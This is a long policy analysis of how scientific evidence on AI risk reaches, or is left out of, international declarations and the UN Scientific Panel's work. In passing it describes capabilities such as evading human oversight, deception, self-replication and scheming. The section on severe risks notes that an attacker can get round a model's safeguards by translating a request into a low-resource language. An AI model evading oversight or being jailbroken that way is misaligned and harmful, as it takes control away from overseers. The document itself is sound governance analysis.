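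A government that dislikes a finding can therefore dispute its wording and also help delay the report until after the decision it was meant to inform. The UN Panel, which has to report every year, is better protected against such delays.

### Could approval work for AI?

A cycle takes years mainly because writing and reviewing take so long. The approval session takes a week or two. In principle, governments could approve a ten-page summary on AI in a few days, once a year.

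Governments would still need time to prepare. If they took a year to review and approve a summary, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow roughly three- to eightfold in that year, at the rate the UN Panel estimates.

Other findings, such as that developers hold most of the important data, could stay true through several generations of models. Governments could approve findings like these every two or three years and leave the latest numbers to the scientists.

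Politics may be a bigger obstacle than speed. When governments met to approve the IPCC's first science summary in 1990, 35 countries sent delegates, and accounts describe the meeting as collegial. Later that year, the session on the overall report ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at one another. By then governments had seen what the text could mean for a treaty. They already see AI as a source of military and economic power, so meetings to approve an AI panel's summary would probably be contentious from the start. The United States, which voted against the UN Panel's members, could block the Panel's summary under a consensus rule or refuse to take part.

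### One slow report and one fast one

In 2024, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed dividing the work by speed between two parallel reports. The UN would publish a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent academics would control the text of a second report, on advanced AI, published at least once a year. Governments might endorse the questions for this second report but would have little influence over the answers. The two groups could share advisers and sign an agreement under which the UN requested the yearly report as evidence.

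This design uses two reports because one can't be both fast and politically binding. It also keeps forecasts, which governments could easily politicise, out of the approval process. Its weakness is that a delegate could dismiss an urgent warning in the yearly report because no government had approved it, then wait years for the approved one. If the UN's authors relied too heavily on the yearly report, governments that had no part in it might reject both.

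The proposal considers two looser models for the UN's role. The biodiversity panel's members also approve its summaries, but usually in less detail. Governments can supply data to the UN's committee on atomic radiation and comment on its drafts, but they don't approve them, and the General Assembly acknowledges the final reports. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues thought the radiation committee's model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

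The UN nevertheless chose a model closer to the radiation committee, so governments approve neither of the two reports they now receive. The proposal warned that a purely scientist-led UN report might dilute the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that governments' involvement brings. It's too early to say whether that has happened, though the American vote suggests keeping governments away from the text is not enough to win their support.

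### Footnotes and a two-thirds vote

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would have given governments a say in a single yearly report through an advisory council of 40 elected member states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the report, and the council would review it. Any council member could add a footnote saying that it disagreed, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote.

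No single government could therefore delete a chart. A footnote also shows who objected and to what, which readers of the Berlin summary could not see. Saudi Arabia's retreat in 1995 suggests that some governments would rather give way than be the only one named, although a government proud of its objection might welcome the attention.

IPCC authors can refuse a change that contradicts their report, but under the Oxford plan 27 of the council's 40 states could overrule the experts. The final report would also need a two-thirds vote, so 14 states could block it. Fourteen votes might be easy to gather against a finding that embarrassed several large countries. The 153 UN members outside the council would have no vote.

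The experts' working groups would publish their own reports twice a year, as preliminary drafts, before the council voted on anything. This offers some protection, because if governments later weakened a finding, anyone could compare the two versions. The plan would be stronger if it also let the experts attach a footnote when the council overruled them.

### Leaving it to a conference

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) would leave governments out of forming that consensus. NeurIPS is the largest and best-known AI research conference, with more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it, and establishing what scientists agree on. In Bommasani's view, the Safety Report already summarises the evidence well, but nobody had taken on the task of forming a consensus when Bommasani wrote the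 paper, before the UN created its panel.

The proposal borrows from the part of the IPCC's work that scientists do among themselves. Working groups would meet repeatedly, argue, and aim for reasoned agreement instead of voting. Where they still disagreed, they would say so, using standard terms for degrees of likelihood. Bommasani answers the complaint that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that they need not agree about everything. A clear statement of where they differ would also help policymakers.

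Such a group could work much faster than governments and draw on far more researchers than the 40 on the UN Panel, and no state could stop it. But AI companies help fund NeurIPS, employ many attendees, and are represented in its leadership. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts of interest as it does when assigning papers to reviewers. That may be optimistic, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else, whereas a consensus on whether frontier models need outside testing would affect nearly every large company in the field.

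The proposal also leaves out what governments gain from approving IPCC summaries. Bommasani judges legitimacy by whether the participants are experts and whether scientists can easily join. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta might also ask whether anyone from their country had a say, and visa problems already keep some researchers away from NeurIPS. A statement from the conference could, within months, tell that minister what researchers believe, but their government would have no more reason to act on it than on any other scientific paper.

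## How much of the evidence survives in summit declarations?

The texts from Seoul in May 2024 contain more technical safety knowledge than any others from the AI summits and the Global Dialogue. Ministers there listed particular abilities that would make an AI model dangerous, and took note of the interim Safety Report. Governments had much more evidence to draw on by February 2026, but the declaration that 87 of them endorsed in New Delhi doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk".

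Only part of that decline is distortion. Several findings did not yet exist when the drafters wrote the declarations, and some hosts called their summits to discuss other topics.

### Seven texts from five meetings

None of the summit texts is legally binding. The Seoul summit produced three: a leaders' declaration with an annex on safety science, a ministerial statement, and a set of promises by companies.

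| Text | Who agreed to it | Severe risk | Evaluation | Loss of control | Scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Developers should test; governments should build testing tools | "Unintended issues of control" | None cited |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | General terms only | Governments may share tests or create them jointly | Not mentioned | Safety Report named as a guide for policy |
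| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons; plan for risk thresholds | Outside testing where risks could be severe | Evading oversight, deception, self-copying | Interim Safety Report noted |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Each company sets limits on intolerable risk | Internal and external testing | Not named | None cited |
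| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 signatories, without the US and UK | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None cited |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 87 countries and 2 organisations, including the US, UK and China | Not mentioned | "Benchmarks" in a shared library of tools | Not mentioned | None cited |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary, 2026 (its four areas of convergence) | The two co-chairs; states did not adopt it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No finding cited |

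### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley said they were concerned about deliberate misuse of frontier models and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They added that nobody fully understood what the models could do, which made the risks hard to predict. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is a fair short account of what researchers knew at the time, because it includes the uncertainty and the reason for it.

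The declaration was vaguer about who should test the models. It gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through evaluations. A separate statement by the UK government as summit chair, *Safety Testing* (2023), covered how governments and developers would work together on testing. Ten countries, the EU and leading developers backed it, a smaller group than had agreed in the declaration that there was a danger. China did not back the statement, and British ministers had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not suit China.

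Six months later, ministers in Seoul were much more specific about control. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces, were getting round safeguards, manipulation, deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. The last phrase is a technical term that researchers at METR introduced in 2023 to describe a model that copies itself to new computers, obtains money or computing power, and adjusts when someone tries to stop it.

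The phrase "capability or propensity" also preserves the distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do, which is usually lost in diplomatic texts. The ministers also admitted that they needed more data on the risks from advanced AI agents.

It is harder to establish how this language reached them. The interim Safety Report was published only days before the summit, too late for that version to shape the draft. But nominees from many of the governments had already commented on the report, and Britain, whose safety institute ran the report's secretariat, co-chaired the summit. Developers were also using METR's term by then. The language could have come through any of these routes.

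The Seoul ministers made one promise that could later be checked. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without protective measures, with "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in France. The British government made this sound firmer in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which described countries as agreeing for the first time to develop "shared" thresholds, a word the ministers had not used about thresholds. The Paris summit statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds.

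Companies promised more than governments did. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it had decided, and check whether its models were getting close to that level. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its limit, it would not develop or release the model. More companies had signed up by February 2025, according to the UK government.

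These commitments led to the safety frameworks that developers now publish, so they had more effect than most of what the governments themselves wrote. But each company sets its own limit. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks, so a company can comply by saying that outsiders have no part. And they promised to share more sensitive information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, which for most of them is the US government.

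### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The Paris statement of February 2025 had a different subject, given in its title as inclusive and sustainable AI "for people and the planet". (A smaller Paris meeting in November 2026 produced the declaration that companies signed.) Governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They said nothing about weapons, testing or control. The Tribune reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

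Both returned for New Delhi a year later. The declaration has seven themes, including skills, energy use and access to computing power. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

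In that section, the governments also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. It could help with testing by spreading evaluation methods, though the declaration contains no results from using them.

The number of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi Declaration varies by source. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88, the embassy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Late signatures probably explain the difference.

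The Geneva text of 2026 has a lower status than a declaration. The two diplomats who chaired the first Global Dialogue wrote it themselves and published it in September, two months after the meeting. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of "emerging convergence" they identified: that AI has great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who can benefit; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

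One of the Dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". The other three are each clearly reflected in the four areas of convergence, and human rights has a whole area. The closest thing to a result from the safety theme is a phrase about "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

### A number: how long a task can AI finish?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR timed skilled people on 170 tasks, most of them in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For the best model they tested, that was a task that takes a person about 50 minutes. This length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024.

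The 50% threshold means that a model with a figure of two hours will finish about ten out of twenty tasks of that length. Employers usually expect more reliability than that when they say a programmer can do two-hour jobs. When METR required success 80% of the time instead, the tasks were about five times shorter.

METR also pointed out limits in the tasks, which had clear goals, could be marked automatically by a computer, and never required working with colleagues. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the set, and much real work is even messier.

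The Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits took place before METR published, so their drafters can't have dropped the number. The Safety Report's October 2025 update was the first scientific assessment to use it, and it kept the 50% standard. The February 2026 edition switched to tasks that AI completes "reliably". The word is reasonable for a stricter standard, but an official can't work out the success rate from it.

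The UN Panel then reported the growth rate for software tasks, a doubling every four to seven months. The range probably reflects METR's slower long-run rate and its faster recent one. The Panel left out the success threshold, but this matters little because METR found almost the same growth at 80% as at 50%. Leaving out the word "software" would matter more, because a minister might then think that AI's ability to do a nurse's or a diplomat's work was doubling twice a year.

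António Guterres mentioned no measurements when he introduced the Panel's report on 1 July, according to the United Nations' text of the *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). In Geneva he spoke of AI advancing "at runaway speed". ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him as warning that companies and governments are deploying the technology "faster than anyone – including the people building it – can keep up". The Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio was nearly as general in an interview before the meeting. He said that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

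These statements may well be true, and METR's trend is some of the evidence for them. But they are about all AI, while METR measured mostly software tasks. Nobody could test "runaway speed" against new data, either. If progress in software slowed next year, a delegate who had heard only the speeches would have no way to notice.

Neither the New Delhi declaration nor Geneva's four areas of convergence includes the number, and there is a good reason to leave it out. The next summit opens 16 months after New Delhi, and at the Panel's growth rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would rise five- to sixteenfold in that time. Any figure would be badly out of date before leaders met again. Drafters could avoid this by referring to whichever scientific assessment is most recent. The Seoul leaders did roughly that when they said they would use assessments such as the Safety Report to guide their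 policies. The governments in New Delhi did not mention the report, although a new edition had come out 16 days earlier.

### A finding: nobody has a reliable way to keep control

The UN Panel's summary states this finding most bluntly, saying that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". Unlike METR's number, which will be out of date within months, this statement will hold until somebody solves the problem. It is also short enough to fit in a declaration.

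Governments had touched on the subject before. The Bletchley Declaration mentioned "unintended issues of control", which implies that something could go wrong but not whether anyone can prevent it. In Seoul, ministers described the problem well and then asked for "appropriate safeguards, such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This wording turned an unsolved research problem into a duty for companies by implying that such a capacity exists and that they need only install it. It was less misleading in 2024 than it would be now, because agents were then so limited that a person could usually supervise them.

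The science became more detailed before the Paris summit. Scholefield and colleagues note that the first full Safety Report listed nine kinds of ability associated with losing control of AI, including scheming, awareness of its own situation, and skill at AI research. Experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. The summit's statement, issued less than two weeks later, mentions neither the list nor the disagreement.

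In 2026 the finding changed several times within days, starting with news reports that simplified it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported a warning that safeguards are "failing to keep pace" with AI's abilities, and a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, is almost the same. The Panel did warn about pace, but this wording suggests that safeguards could catch up with more effort, whereas the finding that reliable methods are lacking means researchers don't yet know what to build.

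Guterres changed the meaning of control. The "single lesson" he drew from the report was that, without shared rules, governments and the public would lose influence over the outcome as AI advanced. He was talking about who steers the development of AI, whereas the Panel's finding was about whether the people running an AI system can stop it from doing something they don't want. Governments could agree on excellent shared rules and still have no reliable way to stop a system. However, Guterres told reporters that Bengio and his co-chair Maria Ressa would present the findings in detail, so he wasn't offering a summary.

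The programme in Geneva left little opportunity to correct this. According to the schedule in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Panel had one hour on the first morning to present its whole report. The safety session had the subtitle "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", meaning how different countries' rules can work together, while the human rights session had "human oversight" in its title. The two sessions ran at the same time, so a delegation of one could attend only one of them.

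Even in the safety session, a co-lead presented safety partly as a way to encourage people to use AI. According to the United Nations transcript, she recalled her colleague Rebecca Finlay's remark that "adoption moves at the speed of trust". Finlay reminded participants that the day before, Secretary-General Guterres had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. Testing models against an agreed standard therefore came up in both his speech and the session, but neither that idea nor the finding about control is in any of the four areas of convergence.

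Governments could have included that finding without committing to a law, a budget or a treaty. They could have written, "We note the Panel's assessment that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." But that sentence would prompt journalists to ask why the governments that signed it allow companies to release such systems, which is probably a strong reason to leave it out.

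### Why words stayed in or came out

Dated drafts of summit declarations are often more informative than public accounts by the people who wrote them. Few drafters have given such accounts, and most who have were defending a decision or promoting the summit.

Drafters of summit declarations usually finish before the scientists have reported, or very soon after. At Bletchley this was unavoidable because the scientific report had yet to be written. The minister who described the summit to the UK Parliament listed the "State of the Science" report among its results, as work that Bengio would go on to lead.

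Timing is a weaker excuse for Paris. The European Commission showed member states drafts of the statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and submitted the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The first full Safety Report did not come out until 29 January, but Bengio's team had stopped writing in early December, governments' nominees had seen drafts, and the interim version had been public for eight months, so the evidence was already available to anyone who wanted to use it. The Council's note to delegations of 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions only a small change to the title.

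The New Delhi text was also settled early. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, a week after the second Safety Report appeared, and its cover note already calls it "revised". Its paragraph on security is identical to the final one, and the rest differs only by corrections to spelling and grammar. Digital Watch summarises a summit session on 20 February in which Bengio discussed the Safety Report with Singapore's digital minister and others. The session took place a day after the date on the declaration and at least ten days after the security paragraph reached its final wording.

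Hosts also had their own priorities. According to the Council of the EU's note on Paris, that summit would have a broader scope than the previous two, covering AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. India went further and put economic development first. The Council's note and the Paris statement suggest that the break with the earlier emphasis on frontier risks came in Paris, but *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), an article in the Indian magazine The Week, places it in New Delhi and counts Paris among three earlier summits that emphasised those risks.

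The search for signatures probably also affected the wording, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the hosts' choices. The most detailed wording on control came from a group of 28 that did not include China, and the vaguest came from the 89 in New Delhi, which included the United States, China, Russia and Iran. A host who wants all four to sign has a reason to avoid any sentence that one of them might refuse. But the United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which still mentioned catastrophic harm. The change in the American government's position by 2026 mattered more than the number of signatories.

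Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A year later, the United States endorsed a declaration that didn't contain the word "safety". The draft of 10 February didn't contain it either, so its absence from the final text doesn't show that the Americans had it removed. They may have objected earlier, the Indian drafters may have expected an objection and avoided the word, or the drafters may never have wanted it. Safety has remained more prominent at the United Nations. The General Assembly used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in a 2024 resolution that all member states accepted, and the organisers in Geneva used it for one of their four themes.

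Britain's stated reasons for refusing the Paris statement in 2025 are hard to reconcile with its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later. The prime minister's office said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, but the government denied this. The New Delhi declaration is no clearer on governance and refers only to "potential security aspects", so Britain either lowered its standard or also had other reasons for refusing in 2025.

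### What people who were in Geneva remember

Accounts of the Global Dialogue conflict even on simple points. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Xinhua lists the priorities in Guterres's opening speech as safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. IISD's list has "red lines" in place of human rights. Both outlets may have shortened a passage about red lines that protect human rights, but their readers would still come away with different ideas of what he wanted.

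The difference matters because civil society groups were asking for red lines. In a report that CADE describes, they asked the co-chairs to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. None of these bans is in the four areas of convergence.

People also disagree about how well science and diplomacy were connected. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the two co-chairs, told reporters on the first day that "we already have the scientific evidence" (transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). She was encouraged to see governments, scientists and companies together. Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, led the safety session together. In their article *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*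 (Finlay, 2026), they say that scientists and diplomats are working on separate tracks, "with no structured way to talk to one another".

López is right that the evidence was presented, and the two session leaders are right that nobody had the job of putting it in the summary. Their criticism deserves some weight because it reflects on their own session. One of them had written beforehand, in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future. Its Governance Can’t Belong to a Few*, that one measure of success would be a shared commitment to rigorous and inclusive scientific consensus-building. The four areas of convergence contain no such commitment.

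Their conclusions are much firmer than the co-chairs'. They want independent testers to check new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release, and developers to publish their safety procedures. They also believe that 170 countries found "some common ground" in Geneva on how to begin governing AI. An EJIL: Talk! review of the statements that delegations submitted is more doubtful. It found frequent calls for some coordination but very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Access to the technology was the recurring theme.

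EJIL: Talk! also gives a reason to be careful with the word "convergence". The EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned international human rights law. The statement by the G77 group of developing countries and China does not mention human rights, and neither do those of Japan and Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! concludes that the subject divides governments, yet the co-chairs made human rights the third of their four areas. The co-chairs therefore had some freedom to decide what counted as convergence, and they used it to include human rights but not testing.

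### Left out, or toned down?

A declaration can omit a finding without misleading anyone if it doesn't deal with the finding's subject. A summit on skills and electricity, for example, can leave out loss of control. Most of the governments in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate and many people without good internet access, so their choice of subject was legitimate, even if it disappointed safety researchers.

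The security paragraph in the same declaration does address its subject, but it describes as "potential" something that scientists, companies and several of the governments' own safety institutes had documented. The drafters added uncertainty that the evidence no longer supported, which is a distortion by the standard of any assessment they had received, including the one published two weeks earlier.

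France was entitled to widen the agenda of the Paris summit, but "trust in AI" remained one of its five topics. Under that heading, the signatories mentioned the companies' commitments and information integrity but left out the dangers that the commitments were about. The missing thresholds are a clearer failure, because the Seoul ministers had set Paris as the deadline for them, and most of those ministers came from countries that signed the Paris statement.

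If delegations in Geneva disagreed about testing and control, the co-chairs were right not to report convergence, and the gap in their list accurately reflects the talks. They did acknowledge that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), which the Center on International Cooperation published, Joris de Mooij quotes that passage and adds that the co-chairs had to deliberate carefully to keep the support of all member states, including over how to arrange the themes. But a list of agreed points can't show whether governments rejected a finding, argued about it or never discussed it.

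The next text will need more agreement. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis to chair the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York. They also have to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI, before a UN review that September. De Mooij suggests using the Panel's work to guide the consultations. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a formal channel for its evidence before May. Without one, the evidence could again arrive too late, because the Panel is due to present its next annual report at the Dialogue, when governments may already have settled much of the wording.

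## Can countries without their own AI testers use the evidence?

Most of the governments that will negotiate in New York in May 2027 have no body that tests AI. Their delegates can read the same scientific assessments as everyone else, but have few people at home who can tell them whether a finding is sound. Some of these countries could still produce useful evidence, especially about how AI performs in their languages.

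### One diplomat for everything digital

Imagine a diplomat who represents a small island state in Geneva. Her country has no safety institute or frontier developer, and she alone covers telecoms, cybercrime, data protection, online trade and AI. The UN Panel publishes its 58-page report on a Wednesday and the Global Dialogue opens the following Monday, so she reads only the summary. During the talks, another delegate cites a test in which a model's safeguards held, and she wonders how long the testers spent trying to break them. A British delegate could message a tester in London, but this diplomat would have to find a stranger willing to answer before the session ended. She will probably stay silent or support whatever her regional group has agreed.

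Nobody seems to publish how many diplomats at each UN mission work on AI, so the available figures are indirect. Just over 40 of the UN's 193 members had joined the early consultations on the Global Dialogue by February 2026, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The low number doesn't reflect a lack of interest, since 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly that September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

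Testers are concentrated in a few places. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes, and no country in Latin America or the Caribbean belongs to it. Computing power is even more concentrated. The UN Panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China had 15%. A shortage of computing power hinders testing less than it hinders building models, because anyone with a customer account can send prompts to a commercial model. Skilled staff are harder to find, and the Panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack them too.

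The Panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), are not engaged in major discussions on governing AI. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) repeated the number four days before the Dialogue opened. But the estimate comes from a 2025 publication, and more than 160 countries took part in the Dialogue in Geneva, so most of the 118 must have sent someone. Attendance has improved a good deal, but attending did not enable the island diplomat to check the test.

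### Briefings, and who pays for them

On 5 February 2026 the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the United Nations, invited ambassadors and other senior diplomats to a two-hour meeting in New York. Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, and people from industry and civil society attended. Participants said that policymakers need clear priorities more than exhaustive technical detail, and that scientists who disagree should explain the assumptions behind their views. They also noted that governments have no shared definition of "harm", no common safety thresholds and no agreed evaluation methods.

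Judging by the United Nations Foundation's summary, most of the discussion was about how the Panel and the Dialogue should work, and little of it was about test results. Two hours is enough time to explain a diplomatic process, but not to teach someone to read an evaluation. The island diplomat might get more help from a card listing a few questions to ask: how long the testers tried to get round the safeguards, which languages they used, and who chose the results in the evaluation's summary.

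The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab, a new programme at the University of Oxford, offers private round tables, tailored briefings and contacts with technical experts. The Oxford AI Governance Initiative argues in *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* that the programme is needed because AI diplomacy has had no time to build up the experienced negotiators and institutional memory that fields such as trade and nuclear security developed over decades. The lab targets senior officials and governments that lead diplomatic processes, so it may not reach a mission with one digital diplomat.

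The lab describes its support as neutral, but the Oxford initiative it belongs to has taken a position in its clients' debates by proposing to give governments a vote on the UN Panel's reports. One of the lab's two directors, Lucia Velasco, is also listed as a contributor to the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues. Her involvement means she can explain the report's evidence accurately, but she is unlikely to be among its strongest critics.

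Geneva has older training organisations. DiploFoundation, which Malta and Switzerland set up, teaches digital policy online to diplomats from small and developing states. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy trains diplomats and military officers, largely with Swiss government money. Switzerland will host the next AI summit and wants to keep Geneva at the centre of such talks, but this interest gives it little reason to slant a lesson on safeguards.

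The newer efforts' funders are harder to identify. The Oxford lab's page does not name a funder, and the UN Foundation's summary names the co-hosts of its meeting but not who paid for it. The General Assembly also holds briefings that need no outside sponsor. Assembly president Annalena Baerbock called one about the Panel on 19 June 2026, according to an automatic UN transcript, but the Panel's report was not published until 12 days later.

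A funder can influence a briefing by choosing its subject, even if every slide is accurate. Suppose a charity worried about engineered pandemics pays for a session on biological weapons, and a company that sells cloud computing pays for one on access to AI. A diplomat who has time for only one session will leave convinced that the problem its sponsor chose matters most.

None of these organisations is known to have published evidence that its briefings changed what a delegate understood or did. An organiser could test this fairly easily by giving diplomats a misleading summary of an evaluation before and after the briefing, and counting how many noticed what it left out.

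### Whose questions does safety research answer?

Many people in developing countries complain that safety research focuses on rich countries' concerns. They see careful studies of whether a model could help a terrorist, but far fewer studies of whether it works in their languages, who can afford it, or what harm it does locally.

The UN Panel supports much of this complaint. Its members write that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. A government whose citizens mostly work on small farms or in street markets can't learn much from a study of Danish office workers. Standard tests of misuse may also miss local crimes. The Panel's example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that might use mobile money and a local language.

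The Manushya Foundation (2026), a human rights group, makes the broader accusation that the Panel collected damning evidence on the concentration of wealth in AI and then retreated into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies". This is partly unfair, because governments told the Panel not to prescribe policies. But the remedies the Panel mentions include cheaper access and computing credits from developers, and a country that relies on credits still depends on the company that grants them.

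The South Centre (2026), a think tank run by developing countries, is more hopeful. It wrote in April that the Panel's independent findings would let all countries engage with AI "on an equal footing". Oweke recounts, however, that developing countries had wanted governments to have more influence over the Panel. Giving every government the same report makes things fairer, but governments still aren't on an equal footing if only some can ask a testing laboratory about it.

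### Intravenous insecticide

The Panel's best example of a failure that English-language tests miss comes from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. In a statement telling patients what they had received through a drip, it turned antibiotics into insecticides.

This example comes from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). The study used sentences from World Health Organization web pages and from discharge notes written at a Boston hospital. Google Translate translated 500 of them into Tigrinya and another 500 into Amharic, a related language. Native speakers judged whether each translation kept the original meaning and how badly an error could hurt a patient, and a doctor who speaks both languages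 checked their judgements.

The insecticide error appeared consistently in the Tigrinya translations. In one note, the translation used "insecticide" both for the antibiotics a patient had received in hospital and for those the patient was taking home. Other errors were omissions. One translation dropped the "non" from an instruction to put no weight on an injured limb, which made it an instruction to put weight on it.

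Nigatu and colleagues chose sentences partly for their medical vocabulary and partly to collect a wide range of errors, so their results don't show how often a typical clinic would get a dangerous translation. They also tried two simple remedies: rewording the English before translating it, and translating through a related language. Each removed some errors but left others and introduced new ones.

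A shortage of data is the likely cause. Translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, and most research on Tigrinya translation has used fewer than 20,000 pairs, according to *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025). A standard research dataset for English and French has about 36 million pairs.

An English test can miss errors introduced by translation. Suppose a tester asks an AI health assistant in English how to treat an infected wound, and it gets full marks for recommending antibiotics. In a clinic in northern Ethiopia, the same advice goes through a translator, and the patient reads "insecticide". The Tigrinya is fluent and the doctor sees only the English, so someone has to read both versions to catch the error.

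The Panel's account could mislead a delegate. The Panel introduces the example with a remark about generative AI, but the study's main results are for Google Translate, not the frontier models that dominate safety debates. The broader point probably holds for those models too. The Panel's second brief, published in November 2026, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

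### Do severe risks settle the argument?

The usual reply to the complaint about priorities is that the worst dangers cross borders. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a United Nations press release about the Panel's first brief, the Panel warns that a local failure of AI agents could spread to other countries. A disease designed with AI's help could spread the same way, and countries with few hospitals would suffer badly. The Panel adds in its July report that the Global South is more exposed to misuse because it has fewer resources to limit the damage. Testing in California whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons therefore also protects people in Dakar.

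This is a good reason for poorer countries to want such tests. It is a weaker reason for them to accept the current balance of research between severe risks and failures like the one in Tigrinya, because it doesn't show how much effort each should get.

The two subjects also overlap. The November brief reports that people can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from. An attacker in any country could exploit this by using a translation tool to put a request into one of these languages. The model's answer might be as garbled as the hospital notes, so testers would need people who speak the language to judge whether it was usable. The safety institutes' multilingual exercise included neither Tigrinya nor Amharic.

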